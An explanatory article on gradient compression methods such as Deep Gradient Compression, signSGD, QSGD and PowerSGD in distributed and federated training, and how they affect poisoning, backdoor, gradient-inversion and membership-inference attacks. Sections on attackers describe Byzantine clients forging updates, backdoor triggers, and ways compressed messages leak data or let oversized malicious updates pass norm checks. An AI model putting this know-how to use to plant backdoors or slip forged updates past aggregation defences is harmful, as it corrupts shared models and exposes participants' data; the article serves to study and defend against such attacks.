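# Gradient compression in distributed training and its effects on poisoning, backdoor and inference attacks

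## What do machines exchange when they train a model together, and who could attack the exchange?

Gradient compression is a family of techniques for shrinking the messages that computers send one another while they train a machine-learning model together. Engineers developed it to save bandwidth, but it also affects security. Someone who reads one of these messages may learn about the data used to compute it, and someone who forges one can damage the model. A compressor is a function that replaces the full message with a smaller one, usually losing some information, and this changes how likely each attack is to succeed.

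### One round of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on a given example. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of examples, because using the whole dataset for every step would take far too long.

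So a gradient is as long as the model is large, and its entries depend on the training examples. A toy case shows how directly. Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and the loss is the squared error. The gradient on one example is then

$$2\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x,$$

which is the input itself, multiplied by a single number. A deep network tangles this relation and a batch mixes several examples together, but whoever holds the gradient still holds something computed from the data.

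When several machines share the work, each one that computes on its own batch is a client (papers about datacentres say worker or node), and the machine that combines the results is the server. A synchronous round starts with the server sending the current weights $w_t$ to all $N$ clients. Client $k$ computes its gradient $g_{k,t}$ and sends it back. The server waits for everybody, averages, and takes one step of size $\eta$, the learning rate:

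$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_{k,t}$$

If the batches are the same size, this is exactly the step that one machine would have taken on all $N$ batches pooled, but computed faster. Many clusters compute the same average without a server, using an operation called all-reduce, in which the clients pass partial sums among themselves until each holds the average.

### Who owns the machines

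In a datacentre cluster, one company usually owns everything. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the typical case, in which a central store holds the data, any client can read any part of it, and up to about a thousand clients take part. The clients have no data to keep private from one another, and their owner has no motive to cheat. Failures are mostly hardware faults. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the largest Llama 3 model's training suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, the majority from GPU or memory faults. Large companies also spread single training runs over several datacentres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community training over the internet. The links between sites are slower, but one company still owns all the machines.

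In federated learning, a central server coordinates many clients as they train a model together, and each client keeps its raw data locally. The clients may be a few dozen organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that cannot pool their records. They may also be phones. Google has trained its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple its "Hey Siri" recogniser. Avent and colleagues give a figure of 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more, so a given phone will probably take part only once.

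To reduce the number of communication rounds, a federated client commonly takes several SGD steps on its own data before reporting to the server. It then sends the difference between the weights it received and its final weights, and the server averages these differences instead of gradients. Here, "update" means either a gradient or a weight difference. Users must trust the server's operator not to pry into their updates, while the operator relies on thousands of devices it has never inspected to send honest ones. Keeping the raw data on the phone helps protect users' privacy but does not guarantee it, because, as Avent and colleagues point out, someone who knows the previous model and one user's gradient can sometimes infer a training example.

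Open training over the internet lets anyone with suitable hardware join. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. A program checked each newcomer's software before admitting it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with at least 70 different participants, and a validator tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they lowered the loss. Both runs are small by the standards of the big companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* put the largest internet runs it considered, which did not include Covenant-72B, at a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4.

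In such runs, sabotage matters more than in federated learning, and privacy matters less because the training text comes mostly from the public web. In Covenant-72B, every participant uploads its compressed update to storage that all the others can read, so each of them sees what only the server would see in federated learning.

### What it costs to send a gradient

ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, has a gradient of 97.49 megabytes, according to Lin, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Gradient Compression*. That is about 780 megabits. Over an ordinary 1 Gbps Ethernet link, one client therefore needs

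$$\frac{97.49 \times 8 \text{ megabits}}{1000 \text{ megabits per second}} \approx 0.78 \text{ seconds}$$

to send one gradient, and as long again to receive the result. It must do so at every step. Ninety passes over a million images, in combined batches of 256, come to roughly 350,000 steps, or more than three days of uploading and nothing else. The server is worse off if it has the same kind of link, since sixteen clients would keep it busy receiving for twelve and a half seconds per step.

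The same gradient takes less than ten milliseconds to move between machines in a modern datacentre, where links carry tens of gigabytes per second. Models have grown much faster than home internet connections. For models with billions of parameters, Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single exchange over a residential uplink takes tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a datacentre takes less than a second. An uncompressed update for a model the size of Covenant-72B, with 32 bits per weight, would be 288 gigabytes and would take almost six hours to upload at the 110 megabits per second that its developers allowed for. Machines can exchange updates less often by taking more local steps between messages, and compression can make each message much smaller. Deep Gradient Compression reduced the ResNet-50 gradient to 0.35 megabytes.

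### Attackers and what they can reach

An attacker's options depend mainly on where in the system the attacker sits.

| Position | Usual goal | Sees | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Recover clients' data, or facts about it | Every update that reaches the server, in every round, and the model | Nothing; it follows the protocol |
| Malicious client | Spoil the model or plant hidden behaviour in it | The model, in rounds it joins | Its own data and its own update |
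| Outside observer | Learn about the training data | The finished model's answers, or its weights if the attacker can extract them | Only the inputs it tries on the model |

A client can also try to learn about other people's data, although it usually sees only the average of their updates. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) lists poisoning as an attack by participants, reconstruction of training inputs as an attack by the server, and membership inference as an attack open to both. A server may also be malicious and tamper with the training process, which is a harder case than a server that is only curious. The outside observer never handles updates, so compression can affect that attacker only through its effect on the finished model.

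Poisoning is any attack on the training stage. A client can poison the model through its data, for example by labeling all its pictures of cats as dogs before computing its update, or directly, by constructing a harmful update without using the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks that degrade the model on all inputs from attacks aimed at a few chosen inputs. The first kind is easier to notice because it lowers overall accuracy, and in federated learning it usually requires control of a large share of the clients.

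A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. For example, an image classifier might recognise road signs correctly but read any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Accuracy tests on clean images will not reveal the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues add that most backdoors planted through client updates fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, though attackers can make them last longer by putting them in weights that training rarely uses.

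Theorists tend to assume a worst-case attacker. This attacker is called a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing, and it can send anything, such as its true gradient with the sign reversed and every entry multiplied by a thousand. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025) assume that such clients can collude, know the server's algorithm and see all messages between the server and the honest clients. Few real attackers could do all that, but a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones, and against a machine that sends corrupted data because its memory is failing.

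Privacy attacks use the information in the update or the model. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an update. For example, a server can recover a recognisable photograph from the gradient that a phone computed on it. An attacker can do this without breaking the protocol, and *VFEFL* (2025), which proposes an encryption scheme for federated learning, names gradient inversion as a technique that an honest-but-curious server may use.

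Membership inference aims only to decide whether a particular example was in the training data. Learning that a patient's record helped to train a model of a rare disease, for instance, would disclose the patient's diagnosis. A simple version of the attack works because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. The attacker may simply observe the updates. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an active variant, in which the attacker tampers with the shared model to make the difference in loss easier to see.

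### The standard protections

Under plain averaging, a single Byzantine client that knows the other gradients can set the average to any vector it likes by sending $N$ times that vector minus the sum of the other gradients. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits what a minority can do. If five clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −1,000 for some entry, the average is about −199, while the median is 1.0. Gupta and colleagues require a robust rule to keep the squared distance between its output and the honest clients' average within a fixed multiple of the variance among the honest updates. The guarantee therefore weakens as the honest clients' updates become less alike. It generally fails once half or more of the clients are malicious, a limit that *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) states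 for Byzantine robustness as a whole.

Norm clipping, a cruder method, scales down any update whose norm exceeds a threshold but leaves its direction unchanged. The norm is the update's length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Machine-learning engineers first used clipping to keep training stable, but it also stops a malicious client from dominating the others just by sending a very large update. Lidin and colleagues used a related method that scales contributions by reference to the median norm. A small update can still point in a harmful direction, and Vassilev and colleagues judge that clipping mitigates poisoning only to some extent and usually reduces accuracy.

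Secure aggregation protects clients from the server through a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the sum of their updates. It often uses random masks that cancel when the server adds the messages. Secure aggregation also hinders robust aggregation, because the server cannot take a median or pick out a suspicious update from the sum alone.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the output of a computation, whatever attack they use. It requires that the probabilities of the possible outputs barely change when one person's data is added or removed. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how much they may change, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter. In training, the usual method is to clip each contribution and then add random noise. The guarantee bounds the success of membership inference by definition, but too much noise makes the model worse, so practitioners often accept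 a large $\varepsilon$. Vassilev and colleagues cite an $\varepsilon$ of 19.61 for the published results of the 2020 US census.

### Two guesses about compression

None of these protections was designed for compressed updates, and it is not obvious whether compression helps or harms security. One guess is that it provides some security in addition to saving bandwidth. If a client sends only one in a thousand entries of its gradient, a curious server has far fewer numbers from which to reconstruct a photograph, and a malicious client that must obey the same limit has far fewer entries in which to put something harmful.

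Compression might instead help attackers. A server can do little except compare clients' updates to identify malicious ones, and compression can make honest updates look less alike. If two honest clients each send a random thousandth of their gradient entries, only about one in a thousand of the entries sent by one will also be sent by the other, even if their full gradients are identical. This raises the variance among honest updates, which weakens the robust aggregation rule's guarantee and makes forged updates harder to detect. According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier work found that naively combining compression with robust aggregation can severely weaken resilience to faulty clients.

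## How does Deep Gradient Compression send one gradient entry in a thousand without losing accuracy?

Deep Gradient Compression (DGC) sends only the largest entries of an update and stores the rest on the client until they have grown large enough to send. Lin and colleagues posted the method in 2017 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Many later compressors use the same kind of memory for unsent values, including *PowerSGD* (2019), which keeps one on every client. The memory also matters for security, because a compressed message can contain values from earlier gradients as well as the current one.

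### Dropping small entries without losing them

Most entries of a gradient are close to zero and a few are large. Strom (2015), in *Scalable distributed DNN training using commodity GPU cloud computing*, took advantage of this when training speech-recognition models. Each client sent only the entries that exceeded a fixed threshold, which cut communication by three orders of magnitude. Aji and Heafield (2017), in *Sparse Communication for Distributed Gradient Descent*, point out that a good threshold is hard to choose and can change during training. Their method, Gradient Dropping, instead fixes the share of entries sent. Each client sends the 1% with the largest absolute values and holds back the rest. This is top-k sparsification, with $k$ set to 1% of the gradient's length.

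Deleting the small entries for good damages training. An entry that is small in every round but always has the same sign would never get through, and the weight it belongs to would never move. The remedy came from Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, who had cut each gradient value down to a single bit. They carried the rounding error forward to the next batch and called this error feedback. It works with any compressor $C$. The client keeps a remainder $e_t$, which starts at zero, and in each round computes

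$$p_t = g_t + e_t, \qquad \text{sends } C(p_t), \qquad \text{and stores } e_{t+1} = p_t - C(p_t).$$

A model with four weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose one client may send one entry per round, so $k = 1$.

| Round | New gradient | Gradient plus remainder | Sent | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2) | Entry 1: 0.9 | (0, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2) |
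| 2 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.6, 0, 0.3) | Entry 1: 0.7 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.3) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.9, −0.2, 0.5) | Entry 2: 0.9 | (0.5, 0, −0.2, 0.5) |

The second entry is not the largest in any of the three gradients, but its stored value grows from 0.4 to 0.6, and the third round's 0.3 brings it to 0.9. That is now the largest stored value, so the client sends it. Without a memory, the client would have sent the first entry all three times. The third entry's −0.1 and 0.1 cancel in memory, so the client never has to send either of them. The first entry's gradients add up to 2.1 across the three rounds, and the client has sent 1.6 of that and still holds 0.5.

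Aji and Heafield tested Gradient Dropping on a Romanian-to-English translation model with 119 million parameters. Dropping 99% of the gradient entries lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, only from 34.51 to 34.40. The machines exchanged 50 times less data, rather than 100 times less, because they had to send each value's position too. At 99.9%, the model still learned but translated worse. Gradient Dropping also needed layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, for a single threshold to work across all layers of the translation model. DGC picks the largest entries in each layer separately and doesn't change the network.

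### Why waiting resembles a larger batch

Suppose that every client holds back entry $i$ for $T$ rounds and then sends the sum. The weight then moves by

$$w^{(i)}_{t+T} - w^{(i)}_t = -\eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} g^{(i)}_{k,t+\tau} = -(\eta T) \cdot \frac{1}{NT} \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N} g^{(i)}_{k,t+\tau}.$$

The right-hand side is one step on the average of $NT$ batches instead of $N$, with a learning rate $T$ times larger. Engineers commonly raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so accumulation produces roughly the step they would have chosen for a batch that large.

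The match is not exact because all the gradients in a real large batch come from the same weights. Here the rest of the model keeps changing while entry $i$ waits, so the client computed the oldest gradients in the sum on an outdated model. This problem, called staleness, gets worse as $T$ grows.

Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, gave the first proof that top-k with a memory converges, for well-behaved (strongly convex) loss functions. They also explained why a memory works better than sending a random selection of entries, scaled up to be right on average, and discarding the rest. Sending $k$ of $d$ entries that way can multiply the variance of the gradient by $d/k$, which is 1,000 at DGC's sparsity. With a memory, an entry that has waited $s$ rounds contains $s$ gradients, whose noise partly averages out.

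Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, extended the proof to the non-convex losses of neural networks. They first show that a compressor without a memory can move a weight in the wrong direction. If a weight's gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, the average gradient is 0.25, so the weight should fall. But a client that sends only the sign will send −1 three times out of four, so the weight will rise on average.

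Their theorem for training with a memory requires that the compressor keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of any vector's squared length:

$$\|C(x) - x\|^2 \le (1 - \delta)\,\|x\|^2.$$

Top-k meets this condition with $\delta$ of at least $k/d$. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the expected squared norm of a gradient, the expected squared norm of the remainder stays below $4(1-\delta)\sigma^2/\delta^2$. The compressed run converges at the same rate as ordinary SGD after on the order of $1/\delta^2$ steps.

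This guarantee is weak for DGC in the worst case, where $\delta$ is 0.001 and $1/\delta^2$ is a million steps, more than a whole ImageNet run. The true $\delta$ should be much larger, because a few entries account for most of a real gradient's length, and Karimireddy and colleagues expect compressed training to catch up within a few passes over the data. But both theorems cover only plain SGD, and most of DGC's experiments used momentum.

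### The four additions

At 99.9% sparsity, accumulation alone did not reliably preserve accuracy. When Lin and colleagues used it with four GPUs, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell by a percentage point. Researchers had developed the earlier methods largely on speech models made of fully connected layers, and Chen, Choi and colleagues (2017) found in *AdaComp* that these methods transferred poorly to the convolutional layers of image networks. In one CIFAR-10 test, sending only the top 0.3% of a fully connected layer's gradient raised the error from 18% to 20%. When they also cut the convolutional layers' gradients to one bit per value, training diverged.

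Lin and colleagues added four techniques. Their equations are easier to follow if each client first divides its gradient by the number of clients, $G_{k,t} = g_{k,t}/N$, so that the clients' contributions only need to be summed.

Momentum correction deals with a conflict between accumulation and the usual optimizer. In training with momentum, the weights move by a running sum of past gradients that fades by a factor $m$, commonly 0.9, at each step:

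$$u_t = m\,u_{t-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} G_{k,t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,u_t.$$

A gradient from round 1 moves the weights by its full amount in round 1, by 0.9 of it in round 2 and by 0.81 in round 3, for a total of 2.71. By then a gradient from round 2 has counted 1.9 times and one from round 3 once. If the clients accumulate raw gradients for three rounds and momentum comes in only after they have sent the sum, all three count once when the sum arrives, and training heads for a different point. DGC instead has each client compute the momentum and accumulate the result:

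$$u_{k,t} = m\,u_{k,t-1} + G_{k,t}, \qquad v_{k,t} = v_{k,t-1} + u_{k,t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{sparse}(v_{k,t}).$$

Here $\text{sparse}(v)$ keeps the large entries of $v$ and sets the others to zero. After three rounds, $v$ contains the three gradients with weights 2.71, 1.9 and 1, the same as in uncompressed training. Karimireddy and colleagues classify this method as a variant of error feedback applied to momentum SGD.

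Local gradient clipping is for recurrent networks, which process text or sound one step at a time and occasionally produce enormous gradients. Engineers normally clip the combined gradient. Under DGC the combined message mixes many rounds, so each client has to clip its new gradient before adding it to the store. To set the local threshold, Lin and colleagues assume that the clients' gradients are independent and have the same distribution, with a typical norm of $\sigma$. The squared norms then add up, the sum has a norm of about $\sqrt{N}\sigma$, and the matching limit for one client is

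$$\text{thr}_{\text{local}} = N^{-1/2}\,\text{thr}_{\text{global}}.$$

With 16 clients, each clips at a quarter of the global threshold. In Deep Gradient Compression's experiments, local clipping behaved much like ordinary clipping. But those clients drew their batches from one shared dataset, and the assumption behind the local threshold is harder to defend for hospitals or phones whose data differ.

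Momentum factor masking clears out old momentum. When a client sends an entry, it resets $v$ to zero at that position. Without masking, $u$ would keep its old value there and go on pushing the weight in a direction that may be out of date. DGC therefore resets both:

$$M = \left[\,|v_{k,t}| > \text{thr}\,\right], \qquad v_{k,t} \leftarrow v_{k,t} \odot (1 - M), \qquad u_{k,t} \leftarrow u_{k,t} \odot (1 - M),$$

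where $M$ is 1 at the positions being sent and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Masking gives up some of the equivalence that momentum correction restores, since in uncompressed training the old gradients would have gone on counting. Lin and colleagues accept that in order to reduce staleness.

Warm-up training raises the sparsity in stages, because the model changes fastest at the start, when long delays in sending entries do the most harm. The stages are 75%, 93.75%, 98.4375%, 99.6% and 99.9%, so each stage sends about a quarter as many entries as the one before. The warm-up took 4 of the 90 passes over the data for ImageNet, and 1 of 80 for speech.

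With all four in place, a client's round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, divide it by $N$, and clip it if the task calls for clipping.
2. Update $u$, then add $u$ to $v$.
3. In each layer, estimate the threshold that only the largest 0.1% of the entries of $v$ exceed. Sorting millions of entries is slow, so the client sorts a random sample of them.
4. Send the entries above the threshold with their positions, and reset $u$ and $v$ to zero there.

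Some of the additions matter more than others. Momentum correction and local clipping helped lower the word error rate on AN4, a small speech dataset, from 14.1% to 12.9%. *Sparse Binary Compression* (2018) credits Lin and colleagues' modifications with up to about one percentage point of accuracy over Gradient Dropping, but found that warm-up only sped up early training and did not change the final result. Lin and colleagues' later code release seems to support this, since its example command for ResNet-50 turns warm-up off.

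### How well it works

On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, with and without compression.

| GPUs | No compression | Gradient Dropping | DGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.75% | 92.75% | 93.87% |
| 8 | 92.92% | 93.02% | 93.28% |
| 16 | 93.14% | 92.93% | 93.20% |
| 32 | 93.10% | 92.10% | 93.18% |

DGC is slightly more accurate than the baseline in every row, but the margins are too small to count as an improvement. A margin of 0.12 points is 12 of the 10,000 test images, and the baseline varies by more than that from row to row. Gradient Dropping is erratic, losing a full point of accuracy with 4 and with 32 GPUs but almost nothing in between.

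The other tests covered image classification on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs; language modelling on the Penn Treebank text collection; and speech recognition on LibriSpeech, which has 960 hours of people reading aloud. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Result with DGC | Update before | Update after | Reported ratio |
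|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Accuracy 58.17% → 58.20% | 232.56 MB | 0.39 MB | 597 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Accuracy 75.96% → 76.15% | 97.49 MB | 0.35 MB | 277 |
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | Perplexity lower by 0.06 | about 195 MB | 0.42 MB | 462 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Word errors lower by 0.39 points (clean speech) and 0.03 (noisy) | 488 MB | 0.74 MB | 608 |

(The DeepSpeech figures are slightly inconsistent, since 488 divided by 0.74 is about 660.) TernGrad, which rounds each gradient value to one of three levels, shrank AlexNet's update only eightfold and lost 0.89 points of accuracy.

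The released code comes with results for larger clusters. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed between 75.9% and 76.8% on 8 to 256 GPUs, against 76.2% without compression. VGG-16, an older and much larger image network, fell from 73.4% to 71.7% on 256 GPUs. That run used batches of 8,192 images, and very large batches can reduce accuracy by themselves, so compression may not be the cause.

The evidence on speed is thinner. Lin and colleagues measured a single machine and modelled the network to estimate that 64 machines on 1 Gbps Ethernet would train AlexNet more than 40 times as fast as one machine, compared with about 30 times for uncompressed training on a 10 Gbps network. Fang, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Distributed Deep Learning Training with Gradient Compression*, built a working system and found that selecting the entries could take significant time, which the model had treated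 as negligible. On one GPU, a standard algorithm for finding the top 0.1% of entries sometimes took longer than sending all of them uncompressed over a 28 Gbps link. They had to write faster selection routines before compression saved time, and a method like this helps most on slow connections.

### Why one entry in a thousand is not a thousandfold saving

A client cannot send values alone, because the receiver has to know where they belong. DGC packs each value as a 32-bit number and adds a 16-bit run length, the count of zeros skipped since the last value. At 0.1% density the best possible ratio is therefore

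$$\frac{32}{0.001 \times (32 + 16)} \approx 667.$$

Lin and colleagues already count this position data in the compression ratio of up to 600 in their abstract. The released code sends ordinary indices instead of run lengths. In one of its settings, which uses 32-bit values and 64-bit indices, the ideal ratio falls to 333.

All the reported ratios are below 667, and ResNet-50's is far below. Lin and colleagues describe the encoding but do not explain the gap, which probably arises because the clients send the smallest layers whole. Fang and colleagues say they do this in their own system for biases (constants added to a layer's output) and for batch-normalization parameters, which rescale values between layers.

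The published compression ratios for ResNet-50, AlexNet and the language model all fit this explanation. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 parameters, of which 54,120 are of these two types. Sending all of those takes 4 bytes each, or about 216,000 bytes. Sending 0.1% of the others takes 6 bytes per entry, or about 153,000 bytes. The total is 369,000 bytes, against 102.2 million for the full gradient, a ratio of 277. If the explanation is right, 0.2% of ResNet-50's parameters take up 59% of each message. The same calculation gives ratios of 597.7 for AlexNet, which has only 10,568 biases, and 461.8 for the language model.

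The ratio also covers only what one client sends. Clients rarely choose the same entries, so the combined update is much denser than any single message. When Fang and colleagues trained an image network on 16 GPUs that each sent 0.1% of the entries, the combined update contained 1.55% of them. Sixteen random selections would have covered 1.59%, so the honest clients' selections overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance.

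### What an attacker can read in a DGC message, and what a client can fake

Lin and colleagues found that at 99.9% sparsity, most parameters are updated only every 600 to 1,000 rounds. Each value sent is thus typically a sum of gradients from hundreds of batches, and momentum correction gives the older gradients more weight. With $m = 0.9$ and a wait of 600 rounds, the newest gradient has a weight of 1 out of a total of about 5,910. Chen and colleagues likewise observed that stored remainders are much larger than fresh gradients.

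This makes the current batch hard to isolate, but a training example can also keep affecting messages long after the client used it, and a privacy guarantee has to account for that. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) keeps the error memory only on the server, and warns that keeping one on each client may increase leakage when the compressor is meant to provide differential privacy.

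Some of what a client sends is not mixed with earlier gradients. In its first round the memory is empty, so the client sends entries of its current gradient, and with warm-up it sends a quarter of them. An entry that the client sends twice in a row is also unmixed the second time, because masking has just reset both $u$ and $v$. Any small layers that the client sends whole are never held back. Lin and colleagues suggest DGC for training on mobile devices, but a phone that takes part only once never sends its remainder, so for that phone DGC amounts to plain top-k on a single update.

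The positions of the entries can also reveal information about a client's data, because the client chooses them using values computed from that data and the server must be able to read them to reassemble the message. In a translation model, they can reveal which words the data contains. Aji and Heafield note that a batch contains only a small fraction of the vocabulary, and a word's row in the input table gets a nonzero gradient only if the word occurs in the batch. If a client sends an entry from that row, the word has appeared in its data since it last sent that entry. A server that logs the positions can also work out how many rounds each value covers. In the hand-worked example, it receives 0.9 in round 1 and 0.9 again in round 3, and it can tell from the positions that the first value comes from one batch and the second from three.

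More machines may receive these messages than in uncompressed training. Ordinary all-reduce passes partial sums between machines, but sparse messages are hard to sum this way because their entries are in different positions. Fang and colleagues and the released DGC code both use all-gather, which sends each client's individual message to every other client. This makes no difference inside one company's cluster, but when the participants are strangers, as in Covenant-72B, it exposes every update to all of them.

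Local clipping offers no protection against a malicious client, because it runs on that client's own machine. The protocol doesn't check that a client has clipped its gradient, or that the values it sends come from its stored remainder. The server can limit the norm of the messages it receives, but to let honest messages through, the limit must allow for values that may have built up over hundreds of rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues' bound allows a remainder up to about 2,000 times as long as a typical gradient when $\delta$ is 0.001. Real remainders are probably far smaller, but the server's limit would still let a malicious client send a larger message than a limit on a single round's gradient would.

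## What other compressors are there, and which are used to train large models now?

Top-k sparsification sends a few entries and delays the rest. Other compressors send every entry at low precision, pick entries at random, or replace the update with a summary that the server can add to other summaries without decompressing it. The choice of compressor affects security as well as bandwidth because it determines which parts of an update leave the client and whether anyone needs to see one client's message on its own.

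### Fewer bits per entry

The compressor in *signSGD* (2018) keeps only the sign of each entry, so a 32-bit number becomes one bit. The server adds up the signs it receives for each weight and sends back the sign of the total:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \,\text{sign}\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{sign}(g_{k,t})\right)$$

Messages therefore use one bit per entry in both directions. The vote also gives some protection against faulty clients, although *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) mainly covers fairly harmless faults such as network errors.

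Keeping only the signs of gradient entries does the least damage when all entries have similar sizes. *signSGD* reports that the gradients of deep networks are dense in roughly this sense, and proves that the method can then converge about as fast as ordinary SGD. Top-k relies on nearly the opposite property, that a few entries account for most of the gradient's length. Both methods have trained real networks, so neither description can be complete. Without an error memory, sign compression can still push a weight in the wrong direction, as Karimireddy and colleagues' example showed.

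Random rounding avoids that problem. The compressor in *QSGD* (2016) divides each entry by the norm of the whole vector and rounds the result up or down to one of $s$ evenly spaced levels, with probabilities chosen so that the average comes out right:

$$Q(x)_i = \|x\| \cdot \text{sign}(x_i) \cdot \xi_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi_i] = \frac{|x_i|}{\|x\|}$$

Suppose there are four evenly spaced levels above zero and an entry is 0.3 of the norm. It lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the client sends 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.3. With zero and the four negative levels, there are nine possible values, so a fixed-length code needs four bits per entry. The client also sends the norm once, as a 32-bit number.

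With a single level, each entry of the vector $x$ becomes zero or plus or minus the full norm $\|x\|$. The expected squared length of the message is then $\|x\|$ times the sum of the absolute entries, which can reach $\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|^2$ if $x$ has $d$ entries. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 5,000 for ResNet-50. Clients can reduce this noise by rounding short blocks separately, each with its own norm. For blocks of 512 entries, the factor is at most $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23.

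### Errors that average out

QSGD is an unbiased compressor, which means that its output is correct on average. *BROADCAST* (2021) gives the usual definition, in which the average runs over the compressor's own random choices:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q(x)] = x, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|Q(x) - x\|^2 \le \delta \|x\|^2$$

A larger $\delta$ here means a larger error. (In the convergence theorem for error feedback, $\delta$ was the fraction of the vector's squared length that survived compression, so there a larger value was better.)

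Random-k shows how large the error can become. The client draws $k$ of the $d$ positions at random, multiplies the values there by $d/k$, and sets everything else to zero. Each entry has a probability of $k/d$ of being drawn, so its expected value is $(k/d)(d/k)\,x_i = x_i$. A drawn entry is off by $(d/k - 1)\,x_i$ and any other entry is off by $x_i$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$\frac{k}{d}\left(\frac{d}{k} - 1\right)^2 x_i^2 + \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) x_i^2 = \left(\frac{d}{k} - 1\right) x_i^2.$$

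Adding up the entries gives $\delta = d/k - 1$, the value in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023). *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (2020) has $d/k$ instead, because it bounds the expected squared length of the message rather than the error.

At Deep Gradient Compression's sparsity, $\delta$ is 999. If clients draw their positions independently, averaging the compressed gradients of $N$ clients divides the squared error by $N$, but it would take about a thousand clients to bring the error down to the size of the gradient.

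Top-k is biased. It makes the same error every time it compresses the same vector, and if all the clients drop the same entry, adding more clients does not recover it. But its squared error never exceeds $(1 - k/d)\|x\|^2$, which is a thousand times smaller than random-k's at this sparsity. *Gradient Projection onto Historical Descent Directions for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2025) notes that biased compression has no general convergence guarantee, even for strongly convex losses, yet top-k often beats random selection in practice. *Beyond Communication Overhead* (2025) attributes this advantage to biased compressors retaining more of the vector. Error feedback provides the missing guarantee, so top-k systems nearly always use it.

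With random-k, the client and server can generate the positions from a shared random seed, so the positions reveal nothing about the client's data. The client sends only the values, which takes $32k/d$ bits per gradient entry. If all clients use the same seed, the server can add their messages directly, but every client then omits the same entries in that round, and their compression errors no longer average out.

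### Summaries that the server can add

*PowerSGD* treats the gradient of each layer as a matrix $M$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and approximates it by the product of two thin matrices, $P$ with $n$ rows and $Q$ with $m$ rows. Each has only $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The client starts with the $Q$ from the previous step and computes

$$P \leftarrow \text{orth}(MQ), \qquad Q \leftarrow M^\top P, \qquad \hat{M} = PQ^\top,$$

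where $\text{orth}$ makes the columns perpendicular and gives them length one. It sends $r(n+m)$ numbers in place of $nm$. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 4, that is one number for every 512, or 0.0625 bits per entry.

Low-rank compression can work because, on a single input, the gradient of a fully connected layer is exactly one column times one row, so a rank of 1 is enough to represent it fully. The gradient for a batch is the sum of many such products, and low-rank compression keeps an approximation of the strongest directions in that sum.

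Several clients can combine their factors without unpacking them because $\sum_k M_k Q = \left(\sum_k M_k\right) Q$. They add up their $MQ$ products, orthogonalize the columns of the total to get $P$, and then add up their $M^\top P$ products, using ordinary all-reduce for both sums. The result is biased, so the method needs error feedback. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that the original method can fail to converge even with error feedback, and offers a modified version that is guaranteed to converge.

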